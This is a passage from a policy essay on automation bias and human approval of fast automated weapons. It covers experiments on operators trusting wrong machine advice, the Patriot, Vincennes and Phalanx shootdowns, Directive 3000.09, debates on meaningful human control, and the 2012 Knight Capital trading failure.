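Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Some received the usual instructions, some learned that they must verify every directive from the aid, and some learned both this and how to avoid the two kinds of automation error. Half saw the word "Verify" beside each directive.

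Students who received the lesson about automation errors followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, against 3.84 with the usual training, but the lesson did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. The order to verify, the on-screen prompt and the second person had no significant effect on either kind of error. The second person also had to solve arithmetic problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, so a colleague whose only job was to check might have done better. Skitka does not report whether the lesson slowed students down or made them refuse more correct instructions.

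Hawley and the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to practice with a machine that makes errors, which is different from hearing a lecture about errors. None of the experiments here tested such practice, so they cannot show how much better than a lecture it would be or how long its effect would last.

Several studies required people to judge the case before they saw the machine's answer. This at least ensures that someone looks at the evidence, and it lets researchers record how the machine's answer changed people's judgments. But none of the studies compared this procedure with showing the advice first, so its benefit is unknown. Volunteers in the face-matching experiment still abandoned correct answers. The extra judgment also takes time and may make people cling to a wrong first answer.

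Removing the recommendation, as the Tomahawk designers did, prevents people from copying it but slows their decisions, since the students had chosen faster with the ranking. If choosing takes longer, a crew with half a minute could run out of time to fire.

Telling people how reliable a machine is seems to help less than one might hope. The face-matching volunteers knew the machine's exact average accuracy but still could not tell which of its answers to reject. A machine that flagged its low-confidence answers could direct attention to them, provided that low confidence was a good predictor of error. Patriot operators would have needed this kind of warning when the system wrongly labeled objects as missiles.

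Explanations also have a mixed record. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the best designs make people think critically about an answer and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Another approach keeps the person's and the machine's judgments separate and combines them by a formula. Hua and colleagues cite research in which this did better than either the person or the machine alone. The simplest rule for a weapon would be to fire only if both independently judge the target hostile. Suppose the machine is right about 92% of targets and the person about 65%, whether the target is friendly or hostile, and their errors are unrelated. Compared with the machine alone, they would fire at about 3% of friendly aircraft instead of 8%, but would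 engage only 60% of enemy missiles instead of 92%. No air-defense commander would accept that during a heavy attack. The rule becomes practical only if the person is nearly as good as the machine.

### How far volunteers can stand in for crews

Trained professionals such as pilots and pathologists also show automation bias, and Skitka reports that a companion study found it in two-pilot crews. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomized trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when an AI chatbot gave them wrong advice. Results from volunteers are therefore a reasonable guide to whether the bias exists and which conditions strengthen it.

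These experiments are a poor guide to how strong the bias is in trained crews. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age, and even they were not trained on the system they used. Experienced crews may know a machine's weaknesses, but they may also have seen it succeed so often that they have stopped looking for them. Even the Navy's TADMUS tests, which used expert teams, did not establish the strength of the bias in trained crews.

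Laboratory time limits also differ from real ones. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, a study of face recognition in Italy, notes that trained operators usually have time to deliberate and check again, but the consequences of their decisions put them under pressure that volunteers do not feel. A missile crew faces that pressure and a short deadline.

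Most of these experiments also tested one person at a time, without superiors, standing orders or teammates. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an armed force's procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than it deserves, the resulting errors come from the organization and would occur even if no operator were biased. Patriot crews in 2003 had training and rules that favored firing at the target on their screens. To measure the influence of training and rules, researchers would have to give similar crews different orders and compare how often they refuse the same wrong recommendation.

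## What the rules require of the human, and the exception for fast defenses

Crews and commanders work under national and international rules that call for human judgment or control over weapons. Whether approval given in a few seconds satisfies those rules depends on what "judgment" and "control" mean, and most of the rules define neither.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

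The directive does not define "appropriate levels". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the update a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. The think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the phrase had become central to the American position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been a significant step. American officials have argued that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. This is reasonable, because a crew facing a missile cannot deliberate as long as a staff planning to bomb a bridge. But it also leaves no clear point at which an approval becomes too hurried to satisfy the directive.

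The directive allows weapons that select and attack targets on their own, usually after a special review. It does not require a human operator in the loop, although a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described it as maintaining that one "has always been in the loop". The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. The examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the directive.

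| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Decide which targets the weapon may engage | Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The system | Stop an engagement | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Other autonomous | The system | Possibly nothing after activation | A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them |

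Under the directive, software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and rank targets, and even time the shot, provided the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. If the computer labels a jet as a missile and a Patriot crew approves the shot seconds later, the crew would count as having selected the target.

The directive includes safeguards against uninformed approval. Trained operators must be able to understand the displays. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in how to exercise judgment, and must periodically review that training so that crews understand a system's limitations under realistic conditions. A service that followed these rules would have told Patriot crews in 2003 that their computer could mistake aircraft for missiles.

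Software that only proposes targets, such as Maven, may fall outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should include software that combines sensor data and selects targets. That would bring target lists under the directive, but a hurried officer could still comply by approving each entry.

### The exception for fast defenses

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from this review, including those that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves very little time to respond, and a saturation attack involves more weapons than the defender can handle one by one. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets,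 meaning equipment rather than people. A similar exemption covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

The exemption has a practical basis, because requiring approval for every shot could leave a ship defenseless. It does not remove the duties to test the weapon, train its operators and obey the law of war. But it does remove an important review for the weapons that leave the least time for a decision. Before a non-exempt autonomous weapon enters service, the senior officials must verify that tests have "demonstrated" that its controls, procedures and training allow people to exercise appropriate judgment. In that review, they could ask to see how often crews refused wrong recommendations.

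The services must still certify the operators' training, but finishing a course does not guarantee competence, as the Army's 2006–07 Patriot test showed.

The exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, so a gun intended for use against missiles remains exempt even if it might mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile. The directive allows some risk of such errors, since it defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission.

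Calling a weapon "supervised" can also overstate how much control its operator has. The directive requires a design that lets operators end an engagement before it causes "unacceptable levels of damage". The Goalkeeper gun fires 4,200 rounds a minute, according to Watts and Bode, so it would fire 140 rounds if an operator took two seconds to notice a mistake and stop it.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

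### The order to rewrite the directive

The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, although it may have finished one without releasing it.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can control. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The definition does not require the correction to come before the harm, so an operator who can stop a gun after its first burst has that ability.

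A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary that he feared a hurried update could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the aircraft-identification experiments and led work on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write the human role into law.

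The Senate Armed Services Committee took up that idea in June, in its draft of the annual defense bill. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require several things that the phrase leaves open:

- Operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene, and take manual control if it fails.
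- They must receive adequate monitoring data.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

A crew could meet these conditions and still have only a few seconds to approve a shot. But the records would help investigators reconstruct what the crew could have known, which the recordings from Vincennes only partly showed. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the bill.

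Companies can also set limits by contract. The Arms Control Association reports that early in 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic after it refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Such a contract term prevents a weapon from operating without human approval, but it does little to prevent approval that is only a formality.

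### Phalanx and authorization in advance

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, has protected U.S. Navy ships since 1980 as a last defense against missiles. Its effective range is about 1.5 kilometers, which a missile flying at 300 meters per second covers in five seconds. In manual mode, the gun recommends firing and waits for an operator. In automatic mode, it searches for targets, tracks them, opens fire and checks the result by itself.

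The gun judges an object by its movement, including its speed and whether it is approaching and could hit the ship. It does not use identification friend or foe (IFF) signals, so a friendly aircraft that moves like a threat can become a target. The main protection is to keep the gun from firing while friendly aircraft are close.

A human officer decides when and where to allow automatic mode. The officer often has minutes or hours to decide, and can check whether a helicopter is due back, whether another ship lies in the line of fire, and how likely an attack is. This is still human authorization, but it covers a period and an area instead of one target.

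An accident in the Pacific on 4 June 1996 shows how human authorization of an automated weapon can fail. During a joint exercise, a U.S. Navy A-6 attack jet towed a practice target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri. The ship's Phalanx gun shot down the jet instead of the target, and both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that the officer in charge of the gun had given the order to fire too early, while the jet was still within the area the gun could attack.

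That order was not a formality, because waiting a little longer would have saved the jet. No enemy forced the officer to hurry, and the danger to the towing aircraft was foreseeable. But after the order, nobody had a realistic chance to notice that the gun had targeted the wrong object. A second approval just before the burst might not have helped much, since the operator would have had only a few seconds to tell the jet from a target on the same course.

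A second accident, in February 1991, was harder to foresee. During the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode when an Iraqi missile threatened nearby ships. The battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse the missile. The Phalanx fired at the cloud, and several rounds hit the Missouri but killed nobody. Advance authorization works best against dangers that the officer can list beforehand. Switching the gun to automatic was sensible under attack, but whoever did so had to anticipate how it would respond to another ship's decoys.

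### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group wanted to rule out control in which a person presses a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing what the weapon will hit. Many governments and campaigners now use the phrase, but they disagree about whether a person must control each attack or can exercise control earlier, through the weapon's design and the limits on its use.

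The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The "tracking" condition requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons that matter to the people responsible for it. The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person who designed or used the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for the result.

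The Tornado shootdown in 2003 probably failed both conditions, even though a person approved it. The Army wanted the Patriot to spare friendly aircraft, but its computer could not do so reliably, and the crew that fired did not know this. A Phalanx in automatic mode could meet both conditions without anyone approving the burst, if the ship was far from any friendly aircraft and its captain understood how the gun selects targets.

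On this account, approval given in a few seconds is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Its weakness is that a navy would struggle to test it, because it gives no measure of how well a captain must understand the gun or how reliably the gun must respond to the captain's reasons.

### Has air defense lowered the standard?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the report accompanying their catalogue of air-defense systems, that decades of practice have lowered the standard of acceptable control. Armed forces added automation in small steps to keep up with faster missiles, and each step looked like a modest improvement. Operators became supervisors, who often lacked time to deliberate, an understanding of how the computer worked, or a clear view of the situation. Governments nevertheless treated their presence as sufficient human control. On this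 view, new weapons are then held to a low standard that no government openly debated.

The catalogue contains some evidence for this trend. Watts and Bode cite a source that describes the Russian AK-630M naval gun as needing no human supervision. They also cite Dutch reports that an upgrade lets the Goalkeeper detect and switch targets faster. The American exception for fast defenses also fits the argument, since it writes existing practice into the rules.

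But a list of technical features does not show how commanders use them. Watts and Bode acknowledge that they do not know the rules of engagement for these systems, so commanders may keep a gun that can fire by itself in manual mode most of the time. Militaries can also add human control to a system, as the U.S. Army did when it added the Weapon Safe control to the Patriot. A newer thermal camera for the French-made Crotale lets its crew see what kind of aircraft the radar has found, and a manager at the manufacturer claims that the camera can distinguish a Finnish aircraft from a Russian one. This gives the operator evidence for refusing to fire, which a few more seconds with a radar symbol would not.

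Defenders of automatic weapons reply that limits on place, time and type of target are a form of control. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended such limits in 2021, along with effective human supervision. Bode and Watts also count operational limits as one part of control, so the disagreement is mainly about whether limits can replace a person's judgment of each target.

A captain can often limit mistaken fire from a short-range gun by choosing when to put it in automatic mode, without reviewing individual targets. Suppose six friendly aircraft a day pass a ship in a way that its gun would mistake for an attack. If the gun is in automatic mode all day, it fires at all six. If the captain switches that mode on for ten minutes chosen at random, the gun fires at a friendly aircraft on about one day in 24. Checking the flight schedule first can reduce the risk further.

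The reply is less convincing for a long-range system in crowded airspace. A Patriot battery in Iraq in 2003 could not wait for an empty sky. A limit on the type of target also works only if the computer identifies that type correctly, which it failed to do in the Tornado's case. Limits on place and time are more dependable because they still hold when the computer misidentifies something.

### The Geneva talks

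Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block an agreement. In a 2025 draft, negotiators called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed limits on targets, duration and area among the ways to achieve it. "Context-appropriate" has much the same weakness as "appropriate levels", because a government can argue that a few seconds of human judgement is appropriate during a missile attack.

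The convention's review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. Nearly 100 of the convention's 128 member states wanted to negotiate a legally binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The United States and other states opposed a specific mandate for those negotiations. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, also names Russia as an opponent and attributes the weaker agreement to resistance from large arms producers.

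Members agreed to begin drafting an instrument to regulate these weapons, but they left open whether it would be legally binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while campaigners called it disappointing.

A ban would not necessarily prevent hurried approval. Ziegler describes the weapons it would cover as those that can kill "without a human giving the final order to fire". By that description, a weapon would stay legal if its operator gave the final order after two seconds. A Phalanx in automatic mode could be illegal even on a ship with nothing friendly nearby, unless negotiators exempted missile defenses. Treaty language could be more precise, but it would have to deal with both cases.

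### What Washington and Beijing said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

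"Involved" is the weaker word, because even an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a name on a list is involved in the decision. "Control" could require more, but China's phrase covers AI in general and does not specify what a person must do before a weapon fires. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Time, workload and refusals

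None of these texts sets a minimum time for a decision, a maximum number of targets per person, or a test of how often people refuse wrong recommendations. Negotiators in Geneva have not yet written their instrument, so they could still add such a rule. Directive 3000.09 requires a senior official to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the autonomous functions, but it sets no equivalent threshold for the people who supervise them.

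The law of war is more demanding in one respect. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified it but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so lack of time is a much weaker excuse when commanders caused it.

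A fixed minimum time would be easy to enforce, but it would be a poor fit for some weapons. If the law required 30 seconds for every approval, a navy could not comply and still stop a missile that arrives in five seconds, and it might switch to automatic fire to avoid the rule. A minimum makes more sense for planned strikes, where it would also limit each person's workload. At 30 minutes per target, one officer could approve no more than 24 targets in a 12-hour shift, though the rule would not make the officer look for new evidence.

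A rule could instead require crews to catch a certain share of planted errors in a simulator without rejecting too many real threats. Evaluators would need many trials, because a crew that caught 12 of 20 planted errors (60%) could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. For a Phalanx, the test would have to examine the decision to enable automatic mode, for example by giving officers a flight schedule that includes a returning helicopter.

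The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, a job that could include such tests. But according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

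## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A minimum decision time, a cap on targets or a test of refusals will prevent mistakes only if it addresses what causes them. The table compares seven cases. It omits the Kuwaiti shootdown of 2026 and the F-16 incident of 2003, because too little about them is public.

| Case | Time available | Competing tasks | What the machine recommended | Independent evidence | Who could refuse or stop | Verdict |
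|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | 3 min 40 s from the captain's first awareness | Gunboat battle, jammed gun, patrol plane, two other ships to command | Nothing; it displayed correct data | Altitude on the consoles; the view from Sides | Captain, regional commander | Captain "prudent"; no discipline |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About 1 min | Watch for ballistic missiles | Labeled the jet an anti-radiation missile | Wider air picture, which the battery lacked | Battery crew | Crew obeyed the rules; British board faulted the rules |
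| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Not published | Not published | Labeled the jet a ballistic missile | Radar plane's report of a friendly jet | Officer in charge at the command center | No discipline |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | 43 s to the first launch | Alert for cruise missiles | Nothing, as far as is public | Airliner's flight data at the Coordination Center | Operator; the center, if the message had arrived | Iran blamed the operator; Canada also blamed the authorities |
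| Gettysburg, 2024 | About 2 min at most; hours to find the faults | Helicopter landing, change of watch, drone reports | Nothing known; it showed "unknown" | Carrier's knowledge of its jets; pilots' calls | Captain, admiral, battle watch captain | Captain "neither reasonable nor prudent" |
| Lavender, Gaza | 20 s by one officer's account; no outside deadline | Dozens of targets a day | Rated men as likely militants | Intelligence behind each rating | Approving officer, strike commander | No published inquiry |
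| Minab school, 2026 | No known deadline | 1,000 targets on the first day | Reportedly recommended the site | Analyst's note, newer images, public information | Analysts, planners, commanders | Findings unreleased |

The evidence for some cases is more reliable than for others. The Aegis system recorded Flight 655's approach second by second, while the account of Lavender relies on anonymous officers and the account of Minab relies largely on leaks.

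### Short time, misplaced trust and high volume

Time pressure is not the whole cause of mistaken authorizations. The captain of USS Sides had almost the same data on Flight 655 as the captain of Vincennes and considered the aircraft harmless, but nobody was attacking his ship. The target lists are better evidence, because people approved wrong names and buildings even though no approaching missile forced them to decide within seconds.

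Trust in the machine explains the Tornado shootdown well but the Vincennes shootdown poorly. Operators aboard Vincennes were misreporting data from the ship's Aegis system, and the crew might have spared the airliner if it had relied more on the computer. Trust in Aegis mattered mainly outside the ship. The U.S. Department of Defense report lists the regional commander's confidence in Aegis among his reasons for agreeing to the shot, and the captain of Sides assumed that such a well-equipped cruiser must know more than he did.

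High volume could help explain Minab, where the school was one of hundreds of targets. But the crews that shot down the Tornado and Flight PS752 each had a single target to judge. On Vincennes, the crew's workload came from other tasks. The forward gun jammed during the battle, and Cox says the ship then turned so sharply that loose objects flew across the control room. Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, accepts that stress contributed to the error but denies that it explains or excuses it. Stress is normal in combat, so a ship's equipment and procedures have to work under it.

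### Evidence that did not reach the decision

In all seven cases, the person who approved the attack did not use existing evidence against the mistaken identification. Some of this evidence was unavailable to them, like the wider air picture that the Tornado battery lacked, and some was on a nearby display, like the airliner's altitude on Vincennes.

This loss of independent information explains more of the cases than time, trust or volume does, and it also explains how each can do harm. When the window is short, people have no time to find a second source. When the list is long, they have no attention to spare for one, and when they trust a label, they see no reason to look.

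The explanation could be true by definition, though, since anyone who mistakes an airliner for a fighter has failed to use some evidence. It is useful only if it leads to a prediction that could fail. The prediction here is that when independent evidence reaches the person who approves, that person should usually catch the mistake. The record is mixed. Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship after someone discovered the false report, and a shout of "abort" reportedly saved the third jet near Gettysburg. But on the Vincennes, Lieutenant William Montford told the captain directly that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain acknowledged this and fired about three minutes later. At Minab, officials reportedly ignored warnings that the intelligence was old.

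Montford's tentative warning went against several confident reports of an attacking fighter. If those reports came from one source, they were weaker evidence than they seemed. Suppose one track in ten is hostile and each observer judges tracks correctly 90% of the time. If one observer calls a track hostile, the chance that it is hostile is 50%. If three observers independently call it hostile, the chance is about 99%, but if two of them are only repeating the first, it is still 50%.

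People can make this kind of error without any automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a U.S. Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorized fire, it hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flags contradictions between sources might have changed the outcome, but he wants a person to make the decision.

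Someone also has to be willing to object. A month before the airliner's flight, Vincennes ordered Sides to fall in behind an Iranian frigate that was searching a merchant ship. According to David Evans's article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Robert Hattan, who then commanded Sides, protested by radio that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters in Bahrain agreed, released Sides from the cruiser's control and told Vincennes to back off. David Carlson, who was about to succeed Hattan, was in the control room at the time. In July Carlson had similar doubts but much less time, and he did not voice them to Vincennes.

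### Three theories of accidents

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* compares three theories of why such accidents happen. According to "normal accidents" theory, some systems will eventually fail however careful their operators are, because they are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to the next. The theory predicts that surprising combinations of small faults will cause accidents.

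The F/A-18 shootdown fits this prediction. It combined radar interference with a misunderstood launcher order, and even the standby rule, which commanders had added for safety, contributed to the accident. The Tornado shootdown fits less well, because testers already knew that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Minab fits even less well, because the database entry had been out of date for years, which gave staff ample time to correct it.

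According to the more hopeful theory of "high reliability organizations", an organization can run dangerous technology safely if it learns from small failures, keeps experienced people and lets them overrule their superiors when they know better. Accidents should then occur mainly where these habits are weak. That fits Gettysburg, whose crew had barely trained with the rest of its group and did not speak up firmly enough.

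But researchers developed this theory partly by studying American aircraft carriers, and Gettysburg was escorting one. Ding's explanation is that many of the operations they studied took place outside combat, where safety did not have to compete with other goals. His doubts about what expert Patriot crews could have done also count against the theory. Experience can even add risk. In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker, killing ten sailors. Its captain had grown used to running the ship's navigation system in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards.

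Ding looks for the cause of accidents in how the software is developed. The armed forces usually write requirements, hand them to a contractor and let operators try the product only near the end, when major changes are too expensive. His theory predicts that accidents will come from problems that operators could have pointed out years earlier.

In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, was an engineer at RCA, the manufacturer of the Navy's Aegis combat system. He pressed for a display that would show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but Aegis went to sea without one. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then held a single meeting of a few hours. More than a decade later, the crew of the Vincennes had to work out from successive altitude readings whether an airliner was climbing.

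Ding's example of a better method is the software the U.S. Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users, and when the program began to fail under the load, they fixed it within 12 hours. This is only one success, and a scheduling error is less dangerous than a mistaken missile launch.

Flight PS752 counts against Ding's theory as a general explanation, because nobody has shown that badly designed software caused the misalignment, the lost message or the unauthorized shot. The officers who described Lavender also blamed commanders' demands for more targets, which better software would not have changed.

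The three theories are partly compatible because they concern different stages. Poor development can leave a crew with a confusing display, weak training can leave it unable to cope, and an unforeseen interaction can then combine with both to cause a shootdown. But a navy that accepts Ding's theory will spend money on bringing operators into the design office, whereas one that accepts high-reliability theory will spend it on keeping crews together longer.

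### Two captains, two standards

Fogarty judged Captain Rogers of Vincennes by what he knew and believed when he fired, but the investigators of the 2024 shootdown judged Captain Hodges of Gettysburg by everything available to him.

The verdicts would probably have been reversed if each investigation had used the other's standard. Hodges thought the friendly jets had landed, IFF was working and a cruise missile was approaching, and given those beliefs, firing was prudent. Rogers had the correct altitude on consoles around him and a warning from one of his own officers, so his decision would be hard to defend under the later investigation's standard.

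It is fairer to punish a captain according to what he could reasonably have believed at the time, but an investigator who wants to prevent the next accident has to ask why a reasonable captain believed something false.

Rochlin argues that the Vincennes inquiry gave too little attention to that question. Its reviewers mainly asked whether anyone was culpable. Once they had cleared the crew and found that Aegis worked as designed, they could only blame the misfortunes of war. Ding counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the official report and none to RCA. According to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the shootdown would damage Aegis, until leaked findings blamed its operators.

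Carlson's explanation is less charitable. He told Evans that if investigators had criticized his silence, they would have had to criticize Rogers too, and then the admiral who had approved the shot. Rogers kept his command, and he and other officers on the ship received medals. But clearing the captain did not prevent reform. Fogarty recommended changes to the displays, and the Navy paid for years of research on them.

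The Navy blamed officers after both the McCain collision and the Gettysburg shootdown. After the collision, it dismissed the McCain's top officers. Federal investigators later found that the ship's touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely, but Ding writes that nobody responsible for developing the software was held accountable. After the shootdown, the Navy criticized the Gettysburg's captain and also spent money on software and training.

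A captain's character may matter too. Carlson wrote in 1989 that restraint was not a strength of Vincennes, according to the Los Angeles Times. An analyst who had helped run Navy war games later wrote to him that Rogers tended to break the rules of engagement in those games. The letter is weak evidence because it was sent to a critic of Rogers, but if it is accurate, it raises questions about how the Navy chose and trained its captains, not only about Rogers.

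Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether the Navy has learned the right lesson from Gettysburg. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators blamed the captain most heavily, but the summary by U.S. Fleet Forces Command does not mention his decision. A senior officer told reporters, including TWZ, that he felt no obligation to publish the disciplinary results. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the jets' crews were upset because they saw no accountability and no action to prevent a repeat, and gave this as one reason the crews' accounts had leaked.

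### The case for firing quickly

Waiting to fire can also be deadly. The crew of USS Stark did not fire at the Iraqi jet that attacked it in 1987, and 37 sailors died. The Navy then removed the ship's captain. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, knew the case well. He had sent his endorsement of the U.S. Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Attack on the USS Stark* (1987) to the secretary of defense ten months before Vincennes fired. He also worried about Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles, which could reach a ship within seconds of launch.

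A failed defense on land can be just as deadly. In 1991 a Patriot did not intercept an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software caused the failure, but a crew that wrongly refused to fire could produce the same result.

These numbers permit a rough estimate of how sure a captain should be. If only lives count, firing is the better choice when the probability of an attack exceeds this threshold:

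threshold = deaths from a mistaken shot ÷ (deaths from a mistaken shot + deaths from waiting)

Suppose 37 people die if the attack is real and the ship waits, as on the USS Stark, and firing always prevents those deaths. If the track might instead be a friendly jet with two people aboard, firing reduces expected deaths only when the probability of an attack is above 2 ÷ 39, or about 5%. If it might be an airliner with 290 aboard, the threshold is 290 ÷ 327, or about 89%.

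By this measure, the case for firing when in doubt is much stronger for the captain the Navy faulted than for Rogers, whom it cleared. Rogers did not think he was choosing between a fighter and an airliner, but Montford's warning gave him a reason to consider that he might be.

However, the calculation assumes that a captain must choose at once with the evidence he has. Gettysburg's crew could have asked the carrier earlier which jets were still in the air, at almost no risk. The argument for speed justifies firing without a check that would take too long, but not skipping a quick one or starting an engagement without knowing that IFF is unreliable.

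### The engagements that nobody investigates

Defenders of fast approval can also object that the evidence is skewed toward failures, because investigators study disasters and the public learns much less about the approvals that were right. Houthi forces tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times before the Gettysburg shootdown, but the Navy does not publish a detailed report on each successful interception.

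Correct decisions to hold fire are even easier to miss. The U.S. Department of Defense report on Vincennes mentions two. The day before the shootdown, USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 that might have been a threat. Minutes before firing on the airliner, Vincennes challenged an Iranian patrol plane and did not shoot after it replied that it was on a search mission and would stay away. Both incidents would probably have been forgotten if the investigation of Flight 655 had not recorded them.

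Investigators cannot tell how much a condition such as haste adds to the danger unless they also examine the successes. Suppose they examine ten mistaken shots and find that eight were hurried. The table shows two possible records of 1,000 correct shots.

| Hurried shots among the 1,000 correct ones | Error rate when hurried | Error rate when unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 3.8% | 0.2% |

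The ten inquiries would look identical in both records. In the first, hurried shots are no more likely to be wrong, because most correct shots were hurried too. In the second, they are about 15 times as likely to be wrong.

To correct this, armed forces would have to log every hostile label or recommendation, the time available, the evidence on the screen, the person's response and what the object turned out to be. The last item is the hardest to get because when an aircraft turns away after a warning, as the F-14 did, nobody may ever learn whether its crew meant to attack.

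Exercises avoid that problem because the organizers know which targets are hostile. Fogarty recommended in 1988 that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with matching transponder codes, close to simulated attackers. Evaluators could then count both the airliners a crew spared and the attackers it stopped. But the test works only if the crew doesn't know what is coming. According to Ding, government auditors had found that crews in earlier Aegis tests could work out the direction, timing and type of the threats.

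Such exercises could also test the competing explanations. Evaluators could give some crews an extra 30 seconds, others fewer tracks, and others a separate source of identification. If the loss of independent information is the main cause, the crews with the separate source should shoot down fewer airliners, even without extra time, and still stop the attackers.

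## Approving the actions of fast AI systems

Armed forces publish little about how well their crews review a computer's recommendations. More is known about civilian systems, because regulators and software companies have released figures on what people do when a machine acts faster than they can check it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the trading software of Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

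In the days before, Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that passed orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new type of order switched it on. The function no longer tracked whether it had bought or sold enough, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, almost 1,500 a second.

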